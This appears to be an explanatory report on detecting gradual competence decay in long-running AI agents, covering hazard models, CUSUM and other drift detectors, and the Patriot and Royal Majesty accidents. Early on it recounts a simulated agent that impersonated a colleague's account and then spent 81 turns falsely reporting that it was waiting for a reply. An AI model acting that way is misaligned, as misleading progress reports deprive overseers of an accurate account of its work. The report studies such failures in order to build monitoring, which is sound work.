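# Detecting gradual competence decay in long-running autonomous agents

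## What gradual decay means and why it is hard to see

An autonomous agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Some agents are robots. Many recent ones are programs that use a large language model to write software, answer customers or run scheduled office jobs for hours or weeks at a time. An agent's competence decays when, during operation, it becomes less likely to do the next comparable step correctly. A decaying agent keeps running and producing messages, code and reports that look much like those of a healthy agent, so the decline is hard to detect.

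*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended without the repository being copied. Each of those reports would have seemed reasonable on its own.

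In live systems the output can be more misleading than that, a pattern Wu (2026) calls "fail-plausible" in *When Errors Become Narratives*. In the personal-assistant system Wu operates, a logging bug put web error messages into a file where a nightly job expected news. The language model at the end of the chain turned them into a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

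### How a language-model agent runs

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, Codex runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. The prompt therefore grows with every pass, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

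The harness is the software around the model that assembles the prompts, runs the tools and keeps the memory. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time, including its own output. When a run is about to overflow the window, the harness replaces the older text with a shorter summary, in a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) reports that most harnesses do this when the window is 90–95% full. Compaction leaves files on disk intact, but a rule that existed only in the conversation is lost unless the summary repeats it.

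The model's weights do not change during a run, and Codex keeps every request stateless, so nothing carries over from one call to the next except what the harness puts back into the prompt. If the agent gets worse during a run and nobody has swapped the model, the cause is in what reaches the model: the accumulated text, the stored notes and files, the tools, or the world those tools report on.

### Compounding without decay

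Longer jobs fail more often even when the agent never gets worse. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of doing each step correctly, and one error ruins the job. Its chance of finishing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In general, an agent with constant step accuracy *p* finishes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges this formula to show that success drops to a chosen level *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. Success falls below one half at the 69th step with 99% accuracy, and at about the 693rd with 99.9%.

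In this example, the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, stays constant, whereas under decay it rises. This chance is called the hazard in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies time until failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the concept to tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found that a constant hazard fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. With a constant hazard, an agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, though it is no worse on Tuesday.

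An agent whose per-step accuracy falls evenly from 99% to 97% over a hundred steps finishes about 13% of its jobs, the same as an agent that stays at 98%. Someone who sees only which jobs finished and which failed can't tell the two agents apart, but they need different treatment. If a restart at the halfway point restores the first agent's early accuracy and keeps its work so far, its success rate rises to about 22%, while the same restart doesn't help the second agent.

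Comparing short jobs with long ones also doesn't establish whether agents decay. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant-hazard view after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. In this distribution, the hazard falls over time if the shape parameter *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which at face value means that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

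*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the hazard, the risk of failure at each step among runs that have not yet failed, can fall across a pool of tasks even when no individual task becomes safer. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty, and runs on hard tasks tend to fail early. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry a 1% risk. The pooled hazard is 5.5% at the first step but only about 2.2% after twenty, because by then most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. Zhao also proved that the two usual kinds of success-against-length curve, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

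The word "comparable" in the definition of decay also matters because making a task longer can lower accuracy even on the steps it shares with a shorter version. Zhao gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which the 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. In the first experiment, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task went on to step 48. Three further experiments, one on a model from another family, found an effect in the same direction. Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which were there from the start, so that part was an effect of the larger task rather than decline during the run.

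A fair measurement compares similar steps at different points in the same run and separates new mistakes from inherited ones. If an agent keeps a running total and gets it wrong at step 10, every later total will be wrong even if each addition is correct. Sinha and colleagues score each step by whether the agent updated the previous value correctly, even if that value was wrong. Accuracy still fell as their runs went on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also reports a drop in step accuracy, from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Some of that drop may be inherited error, because one wrong step in Mittal's tasks can make later steps wrong.

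Some agents do not decay, and an agent's hazard, its risk of failing at a given moment if it has not yet failed, can both rise and fall during a run. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), models played a simulated waiting game in which failure meant eating before the time was up. GPT-4o-mini had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first two or three simulated minutes, and Llama-3.1-8B had an early peak followed by a second rise after minute 14. Only Llama's late rise resembles decay. A monitor that assumed a steady decline in competence would fit none of the three well.

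### Three sources of decay

Context accumulation means that the text grows over a run and retains old errors and stale facts. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's conversation history and found that the more errors the history held, the more new ones the model made. Language models learn in training to continue text in the manner of what came before, so mistakes in the history make further mistakes more likely. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at a late turn than at the start, which suggests that length itself also reduces accuracy. Planted errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering.

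State drift is a growing gap between what is true and what a system has stored about the world or its task, whether in a memory note, a file, a plan or an assumption about its tools. An agent that recorded a supplier's price in the first week and still uses it for orders in the fifth, after the price has changed, has drifted, although neither the note nor the model has changed. The harness can also change. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced some complaints about the company's coding agent to a change meant to save money on sessions left idle for over an hour. The harness was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The agent kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed that it was forgetful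 and repeated itself.

Machines that act in the physical world are subject to sensor drift, a slow change in a sensor's readings caused by wear, dirt, temperature or age. For example, a delivery robot may work out its position by counting wheel turns. If wear shrinks its tyres by one per cent, each turn carries the robot one per cent less far than its software calculates. After 100 metres, it is a metre short of its calculated position, even though every reading along the way was smooth and within range.

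Errors from each of these sources carry over into the others. The agent saves a false position to memory, and that false entry then becomes text in the next prompt.

### Why ordinary checks miss it

Errors usually take a long time to show up in outcomes. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of agent teams and marked where the first consequential error entered and where it became visible. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the symptom appeared was 67% of the run. In 72% of the failures, something in the record contradicted the error before the symptom appeared, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough because most of the runs were short and a language model did the annotation. They also describe single early faults that stayed hidden rather than a rising hazard. But when a decline takes the form of such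 faults, it becomes visible with the same delay.

Checking steps one at a time does not solve the problem because, as Mittal observes, the intermediate steps in runs heading for failure do not look anomalous in isolation. Even an agent going in circles may escape notice. *The cognitive companion* (2026) describes agents that return to the same ideas in different words, so a filter for repeated text finds nothing and an operator may mistake the steady output for progress. Small declines are also hard to see because some errors are normal. An agent whose success rate per step falls from 99% to 97% still gets nearly every step right, and the extra errors look like bad luck until there are enough of them to show that the rate has changed.

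When an agent reviews its own work, it often starts from the same corrupted state. If the agent in the simulated company had checked whether it had contacted Alex Turner, its own record would have led it to answer yes. Adding a second model does not solve this if it reads the same notes. Wu added a language model to criticise the assistant's output each day. It found real faults, but it also had a wrong file path, and a sampling error led it to report a truncation that had not happened. Conventional diagnostic tools failed in a similar way. During a 60-day backup failure, the operating system blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and the pipeline recorded their empty output as normal.

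Wu's system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, and nearly all of them kept passing through most of the 22 incidents in the study. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output found roughly 70% of them. Wu collected only failures that automated checks had missed, so the study doesn't show how many the checks caught. Still, the share found by people is striking for a system with so many tests. Anthropic had a similar problem at a much larger scale. Its three faulty changes affected different users on different dates, and the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Staff at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the faults.

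### Reliability and average accuracy

Most tests of agents report average accuracy, which can hold steady while an agent becomes less reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar means and at similar cost, when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
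- Robustness is how much of its accuracy it keeps when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety, in the narrow sense used here, combines how often the agent breaks set constraints with how much harm follows when it does.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by estimating the success rate *p* for each task over repeated runs, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging the results across tasks. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while an agent with even odds on every task scores 0. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first agent. An agent could slide from the first condition to the second without any change in its average success rate.

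Across 15 models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability despite large gains in accuracy. They keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs. Their protocol repeats each task five times, so it measures how an agent varies between attempts but does not measure how it changes in the third week of continuous work. They call for repeated evaluation over time because reliability can degrade silently as conditions move away from those of the original test.

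### Five kinds of signal

A monitor is a process that tracks an agent as it runs and can raise an alarm. It can use five kinds of evidence, which differ in speed, in the resources they require, and in how much they depend on the agent's own state.

- Graded outcomes record whether finished work was right: the code passed its tests, the parcel arrived, the accounts balanced. They measure competence most directly and usually come last.
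- Behaviour in logs includes repeated actions, long waits, rising cost per task and malformed tool calls, which Mittal found in 21% of runs and more often in longer ones. Logs are available at once, but odd behaviour can be harmless and a bad run can look ordinary.
- Disagreement between redundant sources appears when two records of the same fact part ways, such as a robot's wheel count and its satellite position, or an agent's list of completed orders and the supplier's. The comparison needs no correct answer in advance. It fails when both sources share a fault.
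- Known-answer test tasks are jobs with a solution on file, which an operator slips in among the real ones. They can hold difficulty constant and so come closest to the "comparable step" of the definition. They take up working time, and they reveal decay only if the agent meets them in its current, worn state; a test in a fresh session would have missed Anthropic's bug, which appeared only after an hour's idleness.
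- The agent's own reports cover stated confidence, requests for help and summaries of progress. They are the cheapest evidence to collect and the most exposed to the decay itself, because the agent composes them from the same context, memory and sensor readings that may have gone wrong.

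## The statistics of detecting a slow decline

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics for detecting a change in a stream of data while the data are still coming in. In the simplest version for agents, a person or a test suite marks each finished task as a success or a failure, and after every mark a monitor tests whether the failure rate has gone up. Because a healthy agent also fails some tasks, a small decline can take hundreds or thousands of tasks to detect.

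### False alarms and delay

Statisticians judge a monitor by its average run length, which is the mean number of tasks between false alarms, and by its detection delay, which is the number of tasks between a real change and the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens both. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the trade-off with a series of noisy readings whose average shifts at the 500th reading by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, their detector raises the alarm 60 readings after the change. With a threshold of 1, it reacts faster but also raises a false alarm at reading 112. The right threshold depends on how harmful a needless interruption is compared with an unnoticed decline, and on how rare declines are, because most alarms are false when real declines are rare enough.

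Repeating an ordinary significance test after every task produces too many false alarms, because the test controls its error rate for only a single look at the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of up to 1,000 observations and kept recomputing a standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate. At any one sample size, the bound was wrong about as often as intended, but the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%. Dividing the allowed error rate among all the looks keeps false alarms down but makes the test much less sensitive.

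### CUSUM step by step

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954. Suppose a healthy agent fails 5% of its tasks and the operator wants to know whether the rate has risen to 10%.

1. Score each result with its log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of its probability at the raised failure rate divided by its probability at the healthy one. A failure scores ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.693, and a success scores ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054.
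2. Add the score to a running total. If the total drops below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *b*.

One failure therefore offsets about 13 successes. While the agent is healthy, the score averages −0.017 per task and the total stays near zero. Once the failure rate reaches 10%, the score averages +0.021 and the total climbs. The average score is zero at a failure rate of about 7.2%.

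The reset keeps a good record from hiding a later decline. Without it, an agent's total would be about −167 after 10,000 tasks at the healthy failure rate, and returning to zero would take about 8,000 tasks at the raised rate.

In 1971 Gary Lorden gave the problem its standard form, which is to find the procedure with the shortest worst-case delay among all those with at least a given average run length. The worst case covers every possible moment of change and every possible history before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, recounts that he showed CUSUM approaches this minimum as false alarms become very rare. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) restates George Moustakides's 1986 proof that CUSUM attains the minimum exactly for any required average run length. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the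 change.

### How long detection takes

For rare false alarms, the theory gives a simple approximation:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / *D*

The numerator is the threshold, the height that the running total has to climb. A threshold of *b* = ln(10,000) = 9.21 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 tasks between false alarms. The denominator *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here it equals the average score per task after the change, so it is the speed of the climb. For a failure rate that goes from *p* to *q*,

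*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.10, *D* is about 0.0207 and the delay is 9.21/0.0207, or about 446 graded tasks. The agent fails about 45 of them, compared with 22 for a healthy agent. If the failure rate jumps to 20% instead, *D* is about 0.140 and the delay drops to 66 tasks. The false-alarm budget matters much less because the delay depends on its logarithm. Accepting ten times as many false alarms only shortens the delay from 446 tasks to 334.

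Grading often limits how quickly the operator can detect a decline. If the operator grades one task in ten, the agent completes about 4,460 tasks before the alarm. False alarms also become ten times rarer per completed task, so the operator can use a lower threshold, but the delay is still about 3,340 tasks.

These figures are cautious. In the 5%-to-10% example, a threshold of 9.21 gives several hundred thousand tasks between false alarms, far more than the guaranteed 10,000. An operator who sets the threshold by simulation can lower it to about 4.9, still get 10,000 tasks between false alarms, and detect the rise after roughly 200 graded tasks. The approximation is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting a particular delay.

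### Why a slow ramp is harder

The divergence grows roughly with the square of the rise in the failure rate. When the failure rate is 6%, one percentage point above the healthy rate, each task supplies about 0.001 units of evidence, a twentieth of what it supplies at 10%. An agent that gets worse gradually therefore spends a long time at failure rates that do slight harm but are very hard to detect.

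The same approximation extends to a ramp if we add up the divergence task by task until it reaches 9.21. The table compares sudden and gradual declines from a healthy rate of 5%, assuming that every task is graded.

| Change in failure rate | Tasks until alarm | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| To 20%, at once | 66 | 10 |
| To 10%, at once | 446 | 22 |
| To 10%, evenly over 1,000 tasks | 1,090 | 30 |
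| To 10%, evenly over 10,000 tasks | 4,900 | 60 |

Each ramp figure is for a detector tuned to that exact ramp. A CUSUM tuned to a sudden jump would do worse, because its total tends to fall until the failure rate passes 7.2%, which takes about 4,500 tasks on the slowest ramp in the table.

A detector without a long memory does even worse. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that predict each step of an agent's run from the steps before it and treat a large prediction error as a warning. Under slow drift, each step remains predictable from the last one, so the error stays small. Dubey therefore feeds the errors into a CUSUM, which accumulates small excesses. If an agent's logs contain a steadily growing number, another option is a trend test like those engineers run on a server's memory use.

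### The Weibull hazard

The calculations so far treat decline as something that happens from one task to the next. For decline within a single run, the Weibull distribution gives the hazard at time *t* as

*h*(*t*) = (*k*/*λ*)(*t*/*λ*)^(*k* − 1)

The scale *λ* is the time by which about 63% of runs have failed. The shape *k* sets how fast the hazard rises or falls. With *k* = 2, the hazard doubles whenever the elapsed time doubles, which is competence decay. With *k* = 0.6, the rough figure for AI agents on METR's tasks, it falls by about a quarter with each doubling. Ord gives a *k* of about 0.37 for humans on the same tasks, so their hazard falls by about 35% with each doubling.

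Because tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted *k* below 1 does not rule out decay. Zhao shows that in a standard model of such differences, the fitted *k* is only a lower limit on the *k* within each task. Running every task several times helps separate decay from differences in difficulty, since a hard task tends to fail repeatedly, while a failure due to bad luck tends not to recur. Zhao cites an anonymous 2026 submission that used repeated runs to correct METR's data and found values of *k* above 1. The correction assumes that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task, but Zhao's arithmetic experiments contradicted that assumption.

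Zhao also gives a test that avoids this assumption by comparing two points in the same runs. If the average risk per step does not grow, the chance of completing 48 steps without an error is at least the square of the chance of completing 24. In three tests on Qwen3-8B, the actual chance was below that minimum by 0.50, 0.53 and 0.63. In a test on gpt-oss-20b, with checkpoints at 48 and 96 steps, the shortfall was 0.13. So on at least some of these chains, risk accumulated faster in the second half of the run than in the first. This is better evidence of decay than any curve fitted across tasks of different lengths, though it covers only one kind of synthetic arithmetic.

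### DDM and ADWIN

CUSUM needs the healthy failure rate in advance, whereas detectors developed for machine-learning systems estimate it from the stream. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks the error rate since monitoring began and its standard deviation, and records both values when their sum is lowest. It issues a warning when the current sum exceeds the recorded error rate by two recorded standard deviations, and declares drift when the difference reaches three.

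Because DDM averages over the whole stream, a long healthy record delays detection. After 1,000 tasks at a 5% failure rate, a jump to 10% takes about 400 more tasks to cross the drift limit. After 10,000 tasks at 5%, the same jump takes about 960. A slow decline also becomes part of the average that DDM uses as its reference. EDDM, a later variant designed for gradual drift, measures the distance between successive errors instead.

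Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced ADWIN (adaptive windowing) in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and checks the ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the agent is stable and shrinks after a change, so the operator does not have to choose its length. A gradual decline is still hard to detect, because the older part of the window already contains some of it.

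*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that none of these detectors accounts for the burden of repeated interventions. The detectors also usually work on graded results, and *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls the lack of grades at detection time a major obstacle to using such detectors.

### Alarms only for harmful change

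An agent's work can change without getting worse, for example when customers start asking about a new product that the agent handles well. A detector that reacts to any difference in the data will still raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test to raise an alarm only when a chosen measure of error has risen by more than a set tolerance.

Their method first calculates an upper limit for the healthy error rate from a graded sample collected before deployment. During operation, it updates a lower limit for the current error rate after each new grade, using a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with a stated probability. The test raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance, however often the operator checks.

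On image classifiers, the test separated harmful changes from harmless ones in ways a person looking at the pictures might not have guessed. Shifting handwritten digits sideways looks like the mildest distortion tested, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy the most. Fog over photographs consistently triggered the alarm only at its most severe level.

For gradual drift, the test tracks the running risk, the average error since deployment, so it reacts slowly after a long healthy period. An agent that fails 5% of its first 10,000 tasks and 20% of those that follow needs another 5,000 tasks before its average passes 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, going back to Lorden, that starts a new test at every task and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1/δ. *Sequential change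 detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses another construction and finds that the expected detection delay varies inversely with the size of the increase in error.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops a more general approach, which is easiest to explain as a bet. Before each task, a gambler adds one dollar to a pot and bets on failure. A failure doubles the pot, and a success shrinks it to 94.7% of its size. As long as the chance of failure is at most 5%, the bet makes no profit on average, so the expected pot after *n* tasks is at most *n* dollars. If the alarm sounds when the pot reaches 10,000 dollars, false alarms are at least 10,000 tasks apart on average. An e-detector is any running total of evidence whose expected growth stays within this limit.

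The payoffs in this bet are the likelihood ratios from the CUSUM example. CUSUM corresponds to a gambler who tops the pot up to one dollar whenever it falls below that and otherwise adds nothing. That gambler's pot is never larger than the pot in this bet, so the guarantee covers CUSUM too. The guarantee requires that, while the agent is healthy, each task's chance of failure given everything that happened before it stays at or below 5%. The tasks don't have to be independent.

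Shin and colleagues tried a version of the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points margins, which no standard distribution fits well. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons. The detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extends e-detectors to the inputs and outputs of generative AI, where nobody can specify the healthy distribution needed to set a classical CUSUM threshold.

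### When nobody grades the work

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces missing grades with predictions from a second model trained to estimate the first model's error from its input. Averaging the predicted errors worked poorly because the predictions were inaccurate. The paper instead uses graded data to find a cut-off in predicted error that separates mostly bad results from mostly good ones, then tracks the share of new cases above it. This only requires the second model to rank cases roughly in the right order.

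Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the cut-off method caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, the cut-off method caught 48% and averaging caught 1%. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that good results wrongly marked as bad do not become more common after deployment, which nobody can check without grades.

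A more basic problem is that the second model bases its estimate on the input alone. If an agent gets worse while its tasks stay the same, the share of flagged tasks won't change and there will be no alarm. The tests didn't cover this case, because the first model never changed. To catch decay, the input would have to include features of the run, such as context length or the number of compactions, and the training data would have to include runs in which the agent had already declined.

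A compromise is to grade a small sample. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true grades with many predicted ones, and uses the true grades to correct the bias in the predictions. This seems to suit agents better, since fresh grades reflect the agent as it is now.

Signals from an agent's own answers can be misleading. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three language models in 100-turn conversations that required them to track budgets, stock and similar records. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty. Over the same period, the textual similarity between its repeated replies to a question rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so a monitor that treated similar replies as a sign of good performance would have reported a slight improvement.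 Agreement on the answer itself fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy had been lost.

### Assumptions that agents break

**Independent tasks.** Tasks that share a memory file or a conversation also share its errors. In the CUSUM example, 14 failures in a row are enough to raise an alarm from a total of zero, and a single wrong price in an agent's notes could spoil 14 orders in an afternoon. The alarm would be useful, but it would indicate one fault, not a general decline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing for a change in the distribution of each result given the results before it. Xie and colleagues describe a form of CUSUM that does this, with a similar delay formula, but it needs a model of how one result affects the next. A cruder solution counts each run as one observation, which reduces the dependence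 but leaves much less data.

The CUSUM from the worked example assumes that task difficulty stays constant. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 2% failure rate, and half are hard, with an 8% failure rate, so the average is 5%. If only hard tasks arrive for a while, the failure rate rises to 8% although the agent is no worse, and the CUSUM raises an alarm after roughly a thousand tasks. A run of easy tasks can also hide a real decline. Separate baselines for each type of task solve this if the operator can sort tasks by difficulty beforehand. Known-answer test tasks avoid the problem because the operator controls their difficulty.

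**A known healthy baseline.** An operator who estimates the healthy failure rate at 5% when it is really 8% gets the same false alarm after about a thousand tasks. Baselines also transfer badly between agents. Dubey calibrated a monitor on Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, which did the same tasks with the same tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and distinguished good runs from bad ones barely better than chance. After recalibration on Llama, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one about 88% of the time.

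Sometimes performance falls before a detector can establish what is normal. In Şenol's conversations, accuracy dropped from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within twenty turns, even in the conversations designed as stable references, where the questions never got harder. As a result, most detector settings could not meet a 5% false-alarm target on the accuracy scores.

Şenol suggests pooling conversations that have reached the same turn. In simulations that started from 80% accuracy, accuracy had to fall by about 50 percentage points to be reliably detected within 33 turns in a single 100-turn conversation. Pooling six conversations reduced the smallest detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling eighteen reduced it to 10. Pooling works when agents decline at about the same turn, as they might if a filling context window is the cause. It would be a poor way to find one failing agent among eighteen,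 because averaging in the other seventeen would shrink its drop in accuracy to an eighteenth of its size.

Pooling also leaves fewer healthy streams for checking the false-alarm rate. Şenol had only two pooled reference streams for each model. Even if neither raises an alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

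## Accident reports: drift that no alarm caught

The statistical detectors work only if a decline shows up in a stream of results. In two accidents from the 1990s, the people in charge had no such stream, although evidence of the growing error existed elsewhere. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, the timing error in an air-defence computer grew for 100 hours, and off Nantucket Island in Massachusetts, a cruise ship's position error grew for about 34 hours. Both systems ran without a person approving each step, and neither obviously malfunctioned as its error grew.

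### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery guarding the nearby air base was running but did not engage the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a calculation that became less accurate the longer the battery's computer ran.

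When the radar detected an object that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then processed only signals from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it.

The computer counted time since its last start in tenths of a second and stored the count as a whole number. To get seconds, it multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011…), and the computer had to cut it off to fit a 24-bit register. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2^20, or about a millionth. The error after 100 hours follows from this:

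- Each tick lost 0.1 × 2^−20 seconds, or about 0.000000095 seconds.
- In 100 hours there are 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks.
- The total loss was therefore about 0.34 seconds.

GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate from the centre of the target.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
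| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the last figure would be about 575 metres. By 20 hours the Patriot could no longer track a Scud, and at either speed the shift after 100 hours was five times the shift at that point.

Skeel pointed out that the cut-off fraction doesn't fully explain the failure, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and the error cancels if both times are 0.34 seconds slow. According to Skeel, programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine to help the Patriot cope with fast missiles, but the program did not use it everywhere it was needed. The computer therefore subtracted a time converted the old way from one converted the new way. After 100 hours, it would have measured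 a one-second gap between pulses as 1.34 seconds. Skeel does not name a source for this, but if he is right, the incomplete upgrade explains why the error did not cancel, a question GAO's account leaves open.

Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, distinguishes two design faults: the poor conversion, and the use of time since start-up for a task that needed only the time between observations. Ladkin argues that avoiding either fault would have prevented the miscalculation.

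The failure closely fits the definition of competence decay. A battery could have tracked the same Scud on the same path in the first hour after a restart but not in the thirtieth. Counting successes and failures would have given little warning, because a battery could still track Scuds for most of its first 20 hours and might not encounter one for days. The target's position within the range gate was a much earlier signal, since the shift was already measurable after eight hours.

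### The warning from Israel

American crews had no record of that shift because the Patriot had no built-in data recorder and US commanders decided against attaching external ones, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running.

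Project officials told GAO that the Patriot would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift grows in proportion to time, so the Israeli measurement of 20% after 8 hours put the limit at 20 hours. By the same rule, the shift at Dhahran was about 250%. Army officials did not work out this limit before the attack. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more. The designers had expected the Patriot to move every few hours to avoid detection in a European war, but in the Gulf it guarded fixed sites around the clock.

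The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent Patriot users a message saying that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. They gave no number of hours because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. Because wartime transport was slow, the corrected software did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

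A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so the crew could have removed the error at any time. They could count the hours since the last restart, but nobody had told them that 20 was too many. The project office had the measurements needed to calculate that limit but assumed that the crews did not need it. Ladkin notes that GAO does not say whether the original requirements set a limit on running time. Since the accident, aviation regulators have ordered scheduled restarts for some aircraft computers.

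### The *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the accident in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

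About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and compass heading. The estimate did not account for wind and current, which were pushing the ship to the west-south-west. The error of 17 miles over the voyage equals a sideways drift of about half a knot, or about two degrees off course for a ship moving forward at 14 knots.

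The autopilot continued to correct any difference between the position it received and the planned track, so it kept the false position on the track while the real ship moved away from it. When the master visited the bridge on the last evening, the displays showed the ship within 200 metres of its route. At about that time, people on two fishing boats saw a cruise ship roughly 16 miles west of the shipping lanes.

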